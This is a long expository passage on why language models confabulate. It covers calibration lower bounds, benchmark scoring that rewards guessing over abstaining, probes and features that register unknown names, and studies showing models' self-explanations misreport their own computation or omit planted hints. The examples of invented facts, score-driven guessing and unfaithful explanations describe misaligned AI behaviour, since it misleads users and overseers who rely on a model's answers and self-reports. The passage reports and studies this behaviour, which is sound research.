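δ = |*q*(*A*) − *p*(*A*)|,

the gap between how often the model writes such statements and how often they occur in the text. Pretraining should make this gap small. If a model wrote the statements in *A* too often, scaling their probabilities down a little would improve its predictions, and better prediction is what pretraining aims at. In a chart from OpenAI that Kalai and colleagues reprint, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its success rate well before reinforcement learning, and less well afterwards.

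A model that always answered "I don't know" would never make an error. But it would give that reply far more often than it appears in the training text, so δ would be close to 1 and the bound would allow an error rate of zero. When a model can't distinguish valid statements from errors, it can avoid errors only by being badly calibrated in this sense.

### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues call birthdays arbitrary facts, because no pattern in the data allows anyone to work out one from the others. In their model of such facts, each question has a single right answer, chosen at random and independently of all the rest. For any training method, they prove that with a probability of at least 99 per cent

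err ≥ *sr* − 2/|*E*|ₘᵢₙ − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

Here *N* is the number of training examples, and |*E*|ₘᵢₙ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The singleton rate, *sr*, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by *N*.

If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The exact bound depends on the amount of data. With 100 million birthday statements, the second term subtracts half a percentage point and the third about one and a half, which leaves 18 per cent. With a million statements, the third term alone subtracts 12 points, and the bound falls to about 8 per cent. The bound can't be made much stronger, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated method whose error rate is no more than about *sr*.

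Facts seen once matter because they indicate how many facts the model has not seen at all. A model might well memorise a birthday from a single obituary, but the errors that the theorem predicts concern people it has not seen. If the birthday statements are read in random order, the last one introduces a new person exactly when that person appears only once in the whole collection. So if a fifth of the statements are of this kind, there is a one in five chance that the last statement concerns someone new, and about the same chance for the next statement after it. This is called the Good–Turing estimate, and it goes back to Alan Turing.

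Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version without prompts or abstentions. Despite the title, they write that their result doesn't make hallucination inevitable. They also point out that it doesn't explain invented references. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its author's CV, an institutional web page and several indexes, so few titles occur only once. They suggest that limited capacity may also be a cause, since a model's parameters have to store a great deal besides titles. The models that invented the three titles for Kalai's dissertation may therefore have seen the real title in training but failed to retain it.

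The origin of a rare name is often an arbitrary fact too. Suppose a training collection contains 100 million statements about where names and phrases come from, and 40 per cent of them give an origin that appears nowhere else. There are so many possible wrong origins that the second term is close to zero, and a calibrated base model should be wrong at least 38 per cent of the time. The 40 per cent is made up, and outsiders cannot count the real share for a commercial model.

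Some of the theorem's assumptions fit origins less well than birthdays. A name's spelling often gives clues to its origin, as when a Latin species name honours a collector, so the right answer isn't independent of the question. These clues should help a model with some names, but they also make its wrong answers more plausible. The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no false answers, but real text about word histories contains many. Finally, it assumes that people ask about each name as often as the training text discusses it. In practice, people look up names because they are obscure, which would raise the error rate.

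### Testing the theorem on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the 2024 theorem by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with bigram models, simple programs that choose each item based only on the one before it. Each model trained on 10,000 film records that listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and then generated 10,000 new records. A record counted as a hallucination if it wasn't in the database, such as one that named Christopher Nolan as the director of *Dune: Part Two*.

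As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose in a nearly straight line from about 0 to about 50 per cent. Without its corrections, the theorem would give twice that rate, but it also subtracts miscalibration, which rose with the share of facts seen once. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied a lot between models, so they used the bound only to predict the direction of the effect and did not test it as an equation.

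They then fine-tuned four small language models, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on 10,000 made-up biographies that included details such as birth date, home town, college and employer. Again, the models hallucinated less when there were fewer one-off facts. They also deliberately worsened the models' calibration by repeating 5 per cent of the training biographies ten times during the last stage of training, and hallucinations in the smaller T5 model fell by about 40 per cent.

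The same treatment increased hallucinations in both GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots. Repeating examples at the start of training worked better for those models, but it reduced hallucinations by only 8 to 10 per cent. Miao and Kearns counted hallucinations in biographies that the models wrote unprompted, where a model can do better by sticking to people it knows well. When they asked for a particular person's details, the T5 model was about as accurate after the treatment as before. This second measure is the relevant one for someone who asks about a rare name, because they have already chosen the subject.

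The experiments support the link between one-off facts and invention, but they used only small models and artificial data. Kalai and Vempala, who proposed the theory, reviewed the paper for the journal that published it, so the test wasn't entirely independent.

### Why post-training leaves the guessing in place

Post-training removes many errors, including common misconceptions that the model picked up from the web. It could also teach the model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues think it doesn't fully do so because most tests mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They compare the model to a student taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, who should never leave a question blank.

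Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If a guess has a chance *g* of being right, its expected score is

*g* − (1 − *g*)*L*.

This is above zero only if *g* is greater than *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*). The table gives the result for a guess with a 30 per cent chance of being right.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of the guess | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is above |
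|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.4 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.8 | 75% |
| 9 | −6.0 | 90% |

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 30 per cent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The one that guesses gets 72 right and 28 wrong on average, while the one that abstains gets 60 right and none wrong. The guesser scores 12 points higher if the test counts only correct answers, but 16 points lower if it also deducts a point for each wrong answer.

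Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10. Judging by its instructions, "I don't know" could still score below an answer with invented details. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the work published in *Nature*, adds a comparison of two real models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the later GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers nearly everything and gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors.

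This shows that guessing raises scores, but not how much of the guessing in today's models comes from developers' pursuit of those scores. Kalai and colleagues argue that scores influence every choice in development, from data to architecture, which is plausible. But a company also sets its own rewards in reinforcement learning, and it could penalise wrong answers however public leaderboards are scored. To measure the effect of grading, someone would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with a penalty for wrong answers and one without, and ask both about things they can't know.

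### Stating the penalty in the question

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some national exams use them. Kalai and colleagues propose two changes to how tests of language models apply them. The question itself should state the penalty, and the rule should go into the mainstream benchmarks that developers compete on, because tests made specially for hallucination attract little attention. A question might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75 per cent confident, since a mistake costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2.)

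A model that isn't told the penalty for a wrong answer has to use one level of caution throughout, which will suit some users and not others. Stating the penalty in the question lets the same model guess in a quiz and abstain on a medical dose. The 2026 paper calls questions that state the penalty "open rubric".

Kalai and colleagues tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with the SimpleQA questions, to see whether the scoring would encourage developers to adopt a simple remedy for hallucination. The model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, so a developer who cared about accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the remedy improved every model's score at all four penalties. At a penalty of zero, though,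 the remedy had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

Without the remedy, all four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 their total scores were below zero, so a program that always abstained would have beaten them. A negative total at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than three quarters of the answers a model gave were right, although answering was worthwhile only when an answer was more than three quarters likely to be right.

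Kalai and colleagues accept that the chosen thresholds are arbitrary, since the harm of a wrong answer depends on who is asking and why. They also admit that three outcomes (right, wrong or "I don't know") are too few. An answer such as "some time in autumn" may be more useful than either a precise date or none, and getting a drug dose wrong does more harm than getting a date wrong. In practice, people also don't attach penalties to their questions. A model could learn to abstain when a question comes with a scoring rule and still make up a word's history when someone just asks for it.

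There were only a few signs of uptake by 2026. The *Nature* paper mentions a recent "net score" that adds a point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so guessing is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50 per cent. Most of the popular benchmarks it examined still graded answers only as right or wrong. Other researchers have taken up the diagnosis, and *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) is about stated scoring rules in open models. As its title suggests, any such test has to distinguish abstaining more often from following the stated threshold, since a model that abstains more often may still be abstaining on the wrong questions.

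### Why the invention takes the form of a story

The pressure to guess explains why a model gives an answer, but whether that answer is a myth or a word history probably depends largely on the question. "Where does the name Leilan come from?" presupposes that the name has an origin and that somebody knows it. People who don't know a name's origin seldom write "The name derives from", so text that begins this way nearly always goes on to give a derivation, right or wrong. A model that has learned to continue such text will therefore tend to supply one too.

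Kalai and Vempala give the example of a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". There are no such elves, so any names the model gives would be false. The model could instead write that it has no idea, but they note that such retractions are unlikely because the training data doesn't contain them. The singleton rate has no bearing on this case because there is no fact, rare or otherwise, for the model to know.

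Abbreviations show the effect on a small scale. The question "What does PGGB stand for?" implies that the letters stand for a phrase with those initials. According to the *Nature* paper, ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Claude named a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which doesn't fit the letters, and added that it traded on the New York Stock Exchange. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Horokh and Rizzo's (2026) notes on a lecture by Kalai, records another answer from a Claude model, "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau". The question mostly determined the form of the answers, and the models filled it with words from machine learning, shopping, finance and education.

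The wording of a prompt also sets the genre of the answer. "Leilan is the archetype of" resembles the opening of a text on mythology, and GPT-3 completed it with goddesses. "Leilan was born in" would fit a biography, which gives a place and a date, and "Leilan is derived from" would fit an etymology, which gives an older language and a root. Writers in each genre are expected to supply such details, and a model's training data contains many examples of them doing so. When Google's AI Overviews explained made-up sayings, the word "meaning" in the search had much the same effect. That wording has this effect is an inference from examples. One could test it by asking about a single invented name in several wordings, including one that allows for the name having no known origin, and comparing the answers.

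Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, propose the stronger claim that false text is more story-like in general. They trained a classifier on Reddit posts to estimate how likely a passage is to be a story, then ran it on three collections of dialogue with replies labelled for truth. False replies scored higher on average in all three. In FaithDial, the averages were 0.620 for false replies and 0.518 for true ones, and in BEGIN they were 0.658 and 0.561.

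But people wrote the FaithDial replies, and BEGIN mixes human replies with those of GPT-2 and other early models. In HaluEval, the only collection with text from ChatGPT, the averages were 0.655 and 0.638, a difference of about a tenth of the usual spread between replies. In the more story-like quarter of HaluEval, the true replies scored slightly higher. In FaithDial and BEGIN, "true" covers every reply without a hallucination label, and in FaithDial this includes generic and uncooperative replies, which don't read like stories. Some of the difference there may arise because such replies say very little. None of the three collections consists of questions about origins.

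In a follow-up, *Critical Confabulation*, some of the same researchers (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models could fill gaps in real lives. They collected the timelines of 156 little-known people from an archive of Black writing, removed one event at a time and had models suggest what was missing. They chose people who were rare or absent in the training data of one open model, OLMo-2. The best model, GPT-5-chat, came close enough to the real event at most 59.7 per cent of the time. Most models did best on biographical events, and results improved when the prompt named the type of event. This fits the idea that genre guides the invention, and suggests that an invented biography can be partly right because lives follow common patterns. But the study doesn't compare true and false text, so the claim that hallucinations are more story-like still depends on the 2024 scores.

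### What abstention changes

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, where they argue mathematically that hallucination is inevitable for every possible model. Their main proof lists all models and all questions, then defines a "truth" under which the first model is wrong on the first question, the second model is wrong on the second, and so on. Another proof uses the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given computer program will ever finish running. Alan Turing showed that no program can do this correctly in every case.

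Both proofs show that no model can be right about everything, but they don't show that a model must confabulate. In the first, any output that differs from the constructed truth counts as a hallucination, even "I don't know". In the second, the model must answer yes or no. Mohsin and colleagues mention that a model could refuse to answer, which they say would reveal incompleteness. By the definition of confabulation used here, refusing would be honest, because the model would be admitting a gap instead of inventing an answer.

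Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable. Their counterexample is a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the program never hallucinates. Their lower bound doesn't apply because the program is not a calibrated predictor of text, and a chatbot after post-training need not be one either. In OpenAI's summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues add that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent, because some questions can't be answered regardless of a model's size or search ability. To avoid inventing answers to those questions, a model has to abstain.

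The counterexample is easy to build because the program can check whether a question is in its database. A language model has no such database, so it can abstain at the right times only if something in its computation distinguishes names it has learned about from names it hasn't.

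## How a model registers whether it knows a name

Researchers have found internal patterns in several language models that indicate whether the model recognises a name. Some appear when a model processes "Michael Jordan", and others when it processes an unfamiliar name such as "Michael Joordan". By changing these patterns, researchers have made models decline questions they could answer, and invent answers to questions they would otherwise have declined. But a model can recognise a name without having learned the requested fact, and some invented answers seem to arise in this situation.

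### Reading and changing activations

A model processes text in layers. Each token starts as a list of numbers called an embedding, and each layer adds numbers that it computes from that token and the ones before it. The resulting list at any layer is called an activation. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, has 28 layers and uses 2,048 numbers per token. After the last layer, the activation of the prompt's last token determines the probabilities for the first token of the answer.

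A single number in this list rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers look for directions, which are patterns across the whole list. They use three main tools.

A linear probe is a simple classifier for activations. Researchers run the model on many questions, record the activation *h* each time and label it with what happened next, such as a right or a wrong answer. They then look for weights *w* and a constant *b* such that

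*w* · *h* + *b*

is positive for one label and negative for the other, and they test the result on questions they held back. If the probe works, the activation contains the information, though the model may make no use of it.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. This small network learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

*h* ≈ *c* + Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*d*ⱼ,

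where *d*ⱼ is a direction from the dictionary, *a*ⱼ is its strength and *c* is a constant. Training reduces the error of this reconstruction but adds a penalty for every direction in use, so most of the strengths are zero. One dictionary for Qwen3-1.7B has 32,768 directions and uses 50 at a time. Researchers call these directions features and name them after the texts that activate them, so a label such as "unknown name" is an interpretation.

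An intervention tests whether a direction affects the output. Researchers add it to the activation while the model is running,

*h*′ = *h* + α*d*,

where α sets the strength, and see how the answer changes. They should also try random directions of the same length, because any large enough push will disrupt the model.

### Features for known and unknown names

The finding comes from *Do I Know This Entity?*, in which Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They dropped the rest.

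For each feature, they compared how often it was active on the last token of known and unknown names:

*s* = (share of known names that activate it) − (share of unknown names that activate it).

A feature could score well just by responding to famous basketball players, so the researchers looked for more general features by ranking them on their lowest score across the four types of name. The best were in the middle layers, around layer 9 of 26 in the smaller, 2-billion-parameter model. The top known-entity feature was active on "LeBron James", "San Francisco" and "12 Angry Men". The top unknown-entity feature was active on "Wilson Brown", "Anthon" and "20 Angry Men", and on "Turquoise Submarine" when the text called it a Beatles song.

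The researchers then asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model abstained almost every time. When they altered its weights so that no layer could write this feature, it abstained much less often than the unmodified model. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced abstentions only slightly, but it could make the model invent an answer, as it did for a question about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player, that the unmodified model had declined to answer.

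These effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The vectors added to the activation were also about twice as long as the activation itself. Random features added at the same strength served as a comparison, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the results. But the results only show what a feature can do at that strength, not how much it does in ordinary use.

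The dictionaries came from the base version of Gemma, before post-training, but their features also changed the behaviour of the chat version. Name recognition therefore seems to develop in pretraining, and post-training then connects it to abstaining. A base model can thus register that a name is unfamiliar and still invent a biography.

The signal may also affect whether the model retrieves a fact. Attention heads are components that carry information from one token to another, and a few of them carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. These heads gave more weight to known names than to unknown ones. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature, the heads gave less weight even to known names.

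### From an unfamiliar name to an apology

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how a signal of whether the model knows a name can lead Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller chat models, to decline to answer. They used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to graph how features strengthen or weaken one another as the model produces a particular output token.

One example concerned Michael Batkin, a name that the model had no information about. Given only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with pickleball. But when a user asked which sport he plays, it apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of him. According to the graph, the apology came about as follows:

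1. The question activates features related to sports, which make the name of a sport more likely.
2. The format of a conversation between a user and an assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features. It seems to do this for any question, so declining is the default.
3. The tokens of "Michael Batkin" activate features for unfamiliar names, which strengthen the "can't answer" features further.
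4. Nothing inhibits the "can't answer" features, so they outweigh the sports features, and the reply begins with "I apologize".

When the question is about Michael Jordan, his name activates features specific to him. These activate known-entity and known-answer features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group, so the model answers "Basketball" even though the conversation format still favours declining.

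The researchers tested this by changing how active the features were. When they strengthened the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened the same features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical". However, activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions had to be far stronger than the features' natural activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

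The researchers also studied an answer that the model invented without any intervention. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. It abstained when asked the same about Josh Batson, who is less famous. For Karpathy, several of the known-answer and known-entity features were weakly active, and the model abstained when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough. They suggest that the familiar name had switched off the model's default of declining to answer, although it had no paper of his to name. Once it had begun to answer, a famous paper on deep learning was a reasonable guess.

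Questions about origins may be especially prone to this failure. People often ask about common phrases, which may appear thousands of times in a model's training data but seldom or never with a reliable account of who coined them. If familiarity works for phrases as it does for people, it would make the model less likely to decline to answer, even though it lacks the fact. This is a conjecture, because the experiments covered people, films and the like, not the history of expressions. It is less clear how this would apply to made-up sayings such as "you can't lick a badger twice", in which every word is familiar but the whole is not.

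### Is the probe detecting the model's knowledge?

Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature in an older Gemma chat model that tended to be more active before wrong answers than before right ones. In ordinary text, it responds to statements that something is unknown, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. If the model got one question right and another wrong, comparing the feature's strength on the two would identify the wrong answer about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The feature may partly respond to how hard the question is, so it may not be purely a measure of the model's uncertainty.

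Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of geography questions correctly, but only 10 per cent of cinema questions. A probe that detects only the topic can predict "right" for geography and "wrong" for cinema, and 90 per cent of its predictions will be correct. A classifier could do just as well from the words of the question, without access to the model's activations.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe several such shortcuts besides topic. A question with two options gives the model an even chance of guessing correctly, so a probe can predict better by recognising the format. Faulty answer keys can also improve a probe's predictions. If a key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong, and the probe can learn which types of question have incomplete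 keys. The three researchers also criticise a test called SelfAware, which labels "Do you like to go to the mountains?" unanswerable. That label doesn't depend on how much a model has learned, so identifying such questions requires only reading comprehension.

Their remedy is a subtraction:

contribution of the model's own state ≈ success of the full prediction − success from the question alone.

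By this measure, existing methods of predicting hallucinations relied heavily on the question. The subtraction is rough because the two sources overlap. Models know less about obscure topics, and the formula counts all of that overlap as coming from the question.

Another way to rule out topic is to train a classifier on one subject and test it on others. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025) asked Llama 3 8B about famous and invented things in eight categories, including proteins, airports, celebrities and English words (such as the invented "Brindish"). They recorded the activation just before the first token of the answer. A simple classifier trained only on the celebrities separated famous from invented things in the other seven categories with 91.5 to 99 per cent accuracy. A classifier trained only on the medical questions performed near chance in the other categories.

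When they also trained the classifier on prompts that name something but require no knowledge of it, such as a request for the last letter of "Marie Curie", it did little better than chance on the original questions. The signal at the end of the prompt therefore seems to depend on whether the question calls for facts about the name. Ferrando and colleagues had measured at the name itself, so both results may be right. The model may register familiarity at the name and carry it forward only when the question calls for such facts.

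Ardoin and colleagues also changed the model's answers. Asked for the early signs of "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", an invented disease, the unmodified model listed headaches, facial pain and numbness. It replied that there was no such disorder when pushed in one direction, and listed a new set of symptoms when pushed in the other. Moderate pushes against confabulation left most answers about real things intact, but extreme ones made the model lose those too. All of this work compares famous things with invented ones, but a familiar name with one missing fact, as in the question about Karpathy, is a harder case.

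### ConfabQA

Kazei's preprint *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (3 November 2026) includes the missing control in a test called ConfabQA. The test has 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Some ask for well-known facts, some for obscure facts that were probably in the training data, and the rest for events after the training cutoff, the date when that data ends. The obscure facts are the control, because without them a probe could predict most of the wrong answers just by detecting recent dates.

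Qwen3-1.7B, the main model in the study, gave these answers:

| Questions | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known, before the cutoff (143) | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Obscure, before the cutoff (153) | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| After the cutoff (488) | 95 | 147 | 246 |
| All (784) | 235 | 147 | 402 |

The model abstained only on questions about events after the cutoff. It answered every older question and got 156 of them wrong. It named Konrad Adenauer as West German chancellor from 1969 to 1974, when Willy Brandt held the office, and credited Krzysztof Kieślowski's film *Three Colours: Blue* to Jean-Pierre Jeunet. Nearly all the questions about later events name a year, and that date probably prompts this model to abstain. A question about the origin of an old phrase contains no such cue, so the model would presumably answer it.

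Token probabilities were a poor guide to whether an answer was correct. They averaged about 0.90 in correct answers and 0.86 in the others, with much overlap, and the five most confident wrong answers averaged about 0.95.

Kazei then trained probes on the activation just before the answer and compared them with four classifiers without access to it. One used the words of the question, and another used simple features such as the question's length and any year in it. The third also used the subject, and the fourth used both the subject and the difficulty category. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the probe's margin over the best of the four classifiers in percentage points.

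| Prediction | Best without activations | Probe | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention or wrong answer | 82.0 | 89.4 | +7.4 |
| The same, only questions after the cutoff | 77.4 | 87.0 | +9.6 |
| Correct or not, all questions | 80.0 | 82.4 | +2.4 |
| Correct or not, only questions before the cutoff | 81.8 | 84.8 | +3.0 |
| Correct or not, only obscure facts | 83.0 | 80.5 | −2.5 |

Qwen's activation thus shows whether the model is about to abstain, but it adds almost no information about whether an answer will be right. The first result is not very surprising, because the last activation produces the first word and so must contain the choice of opening in some form. The probe is detecting the start of a stock phrase. The direction it found mainly raises the probability of variants of the token "as", and Qwen's abstentions nearly always begin with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023" or something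 similar.

Interventions confirmed this. Kazei took thirty questions that the model had answered wrongly and pushed the activation towards abstention. At the two highest strengths, 97 and 100 per cent of the new answers opened with the usual words of an abstention, but only 30 per cent were abstentions. Most of the others went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to start with those words, without touching its activations, also produced abstentions about a third of the time. The opening words therefore account for the whole effect, and making the model say them is a poor way to stop it from inventing an answer.

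Pushing the model away from abstention turned 77 per cent of a set of abstentions into wrong answers and brought out almost no hidden knowledge. It hardly changed answers that had been correct. About half of those correct answers also stayed correct under the push towards abstention, giving the right fact after a hesitant opening.

The labels may be unreliable. Qwen graded its own answers and counted "As of January 2025, there is no Secretary of the Treasury" as an abstention, although it is a false statement presented as fact. A Gemini model with web search later regraded all the answers. Its labels matched 87 per cent of Qwen's, but it marked 38 of the abstentions as wrong answers. With the new labels, the probe's margin over the classifier that used only the question's words fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points. Kazei had also used Gemini to generate the questions and reference answers, and did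 not check the answers systematically. An automated audit of the 400 unverified ones, which all concern events after the cutoff, flagged 22 as wrong or based on a false premise and 43 as ambiguous.

Other small models behaved differently. The probe predicted abstentions with a margin of 16.3 points on Gemma 2 2B, but only 2.2 on Llama 3.2 3B, which is within the noise. On two older sets of factual questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, Llama's activations did help predict whether an answer would be correct, with margins of 24.9 and 21.3 points. Qwen's margins were 4.4 and 9.6. A Qwen model with more than twice as many parameters reached only 5.8 on PopQA, so size doesn't explain the difference.

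Kazei suspects that post-training is the cause. Meta looked for questions that Llama 3 answered confidently but wrongly, and used them to train it to decline. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage. Confirming the explanation would require training the same model with and without that stage.

### Does every model decline by default?

According to the Anthropic researchers, Claude 3.5 Haiku abstains unless it recognises something. Qwen3-1.7B, by contrast, seems to attempt an answer unless something, such as a recent date, prompts it to abstain. Kazei searched the 32,768 features of its dictionary for one that marks confabulation and found only features for topics, phrasing and answer format. Llama 3.2 3B is more like Claude, since it abstained on 475 of the 487 questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly.

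Kazei also counts Gemma 2 among the models that decline by default, but the earlier experiments only partly support this. The unmodified Gemma abstained on some of the unknown names, and it needed a strong intervention to abstain on nearly all of them.

Behaviour alone also suggests that the default varies between models. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), a study of which people and projects models recognise, found that some models often answered "unknown", while others always produced a confident-looking biography. Post-training is a likely reason, especially if it rewards guessing.

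Results from 2026 differ on whether confabulations have distinctive internal features. *HalluSAE* (2026) reports features that correspond to specific kinds of hallucination, such as a shifted number or one entity confused with another. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kazei, who looked for a feature common to all confabulations and found none. Kazei also used a single dictionary that captured only about half of the variation in the activations, and so could have missed such a feature.

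The most direct challenge to using these features as a remedy comes from Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*. Vicentino found the same recognition signal in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model, again in the middle layers. Given a known and an unknown name, the best single feature ranked them correctly about 81 per cent of the time, and an ordinary linear probe did at least as well. But strengthening or weakening that feature did not change when the model abstained.

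Removing 200 features at once had a clear effect, while removing random sets of the same size did not. However, the effect was that the model invented more answers. Wrong answers about known names rose from 62 to 77 per cent, and correct ones fell from 8 per cent to none. The result is hard to interpret because 8 per cent is a strangely low starting rate for names the model is supposed to know. It still shows why researchers who change how often a model abstains also need to check whether its answers are correct.

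### From small models to leading ones

The existence of a recognition signal is the finding most likely to hold for today's leading models. Researchers have found the signal in models from Google, Meta, Alibaba and Anthropic, including one with 27 billion parameters. It is less certain how strongly the signal affects whether a model abstains. A single feature had a strong effect in the smallest Gemma 2 model, a weaker one in models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, and none in Qwen3.6-27B. Larger models may spread the signal over many features, or their feature dictionaries may describe them less well.

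The evidence for a default to decline comes mainly from one commercial model, which its own developer studied using a handful of names. All the models tested with ConfabQA have between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, so neither their error rates nor the one-in-three result should be applied to leading chatbots. Those chatbots are better at recognising gaps in their knowledge. In the test with invented microbes, for example, the best models almost never claimed to know one. A working recognition signal would explain that, but so would other mechanisms, and outsiders can't record the activations of closed models to find out.

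Even where the signal exists, asking the model whether it knows a name may not help much. Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller Gemma 2 "Are you sure you know", followed by a name and a request for yes or no. It leaned towards "yes" even for names it didn't know. Strengthening the known-entity feature made "yes" still more likely, and strengthening the unknown-name feature made it less likely for known names, but the model's answers reflected its internal signal only weakly. The Anthropic researchers found a similar gap between how Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers and how it explained the sum.

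## Models' explanations of their own outputs and their own past

When asked to add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. When asked how it got that answer, it describes the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, then add the one to 3 and 5. Anthropic researchers traced the model's arithmetic in 2025 and found that it had used a different method.

Two sets of features work on the sum at the same time. One set estimates the total, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other uses only the last digits and works like a lookup table, in which 6 and 9 give 5. Together, these results give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. The method involves no carrying and works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true total.

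Carrying the one is a valid way to reach 95, but the explanation is wrong about how the model got the answer. Other models seem to add in yet another way. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as positions on a helix, and proposed that the models add by combining two positions to get a third.

Claude gave its answer at once. The same explanation could be true if a model wrote out the carrying before giving the total, because the written steps would become part of its context and could shape the answer.

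### Why an explanation need not match the computation

A self-explanation is a model's statement about why or how it produced an output. The argument that such statements are confabulated has three premises: models learn to explain things from explanations that people wrote, they are asked about an output after the computation that produced it, and training does not necessarily tie their reports to that computation.

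The claim about training is the strongest of these. When a training text explains a sum, pretraining teaches the model only to predict the explanation's words. Suppose two models add by different methods but always give the same answers. The text pushes both towards the same explanation, so at least one will learn a false account of itself. Ratings in post-training don't solve this, because raters can see whether the explanation is clear and the arithmetic is correct, but not which features were active in the model.

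However, a model's reports could still be linked to its computation, even if they need not be. Such a link might develop without anyone intending it, or developers might train for it.

Models also learn to explain from people, but a learned explanation can still be correct. A model may accurately describe itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, because its developers trained it to. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives this as an example of a correct self-description that doesn't require the model to inspect its own workings. The model would give the same description if its design were different but its training text were the same.

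The premise about timing is the weakest. A model stores intermediate results for every token in its context, and its attention heads use them when it writes later tokens. A model asked about an earlier output can therefore still access some of the intermediate results from producing it. Whether models use these results when they explain their outputs has to be tested.

Some causes of a model's output can't be found inside the network. If the sampling program draws the second most likely token, it does so because of a random number that never entered the network. The history of the model's training can't be found there either. A ChatGPT model with perfect access to its own activations might report that "goblin" had scored highly, but it wouldn't find OpenAI's reward signal in them.

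### Planted hints

Researchers can test a model's explanation without looking inside the model if they control one of the causes of its answer. They ask a question, ask it again with a hint that favours a particular answer, and select the cases where the model switches to that answer. The hint probably caused the switch, since nothing else changed, but careful researchers also repeat the question without the hint to see how often the answer changes anyway. The researchers then check whether the model's written explanation mentions the hint. Nisbett and Wilson tested their students' explanations in much the same way.

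*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a 2023 experiment in which the prompt contained multiple-choice examples whose correct answer always came first. Models followed the pattern in their own answers but didn't mention it in their explanations.

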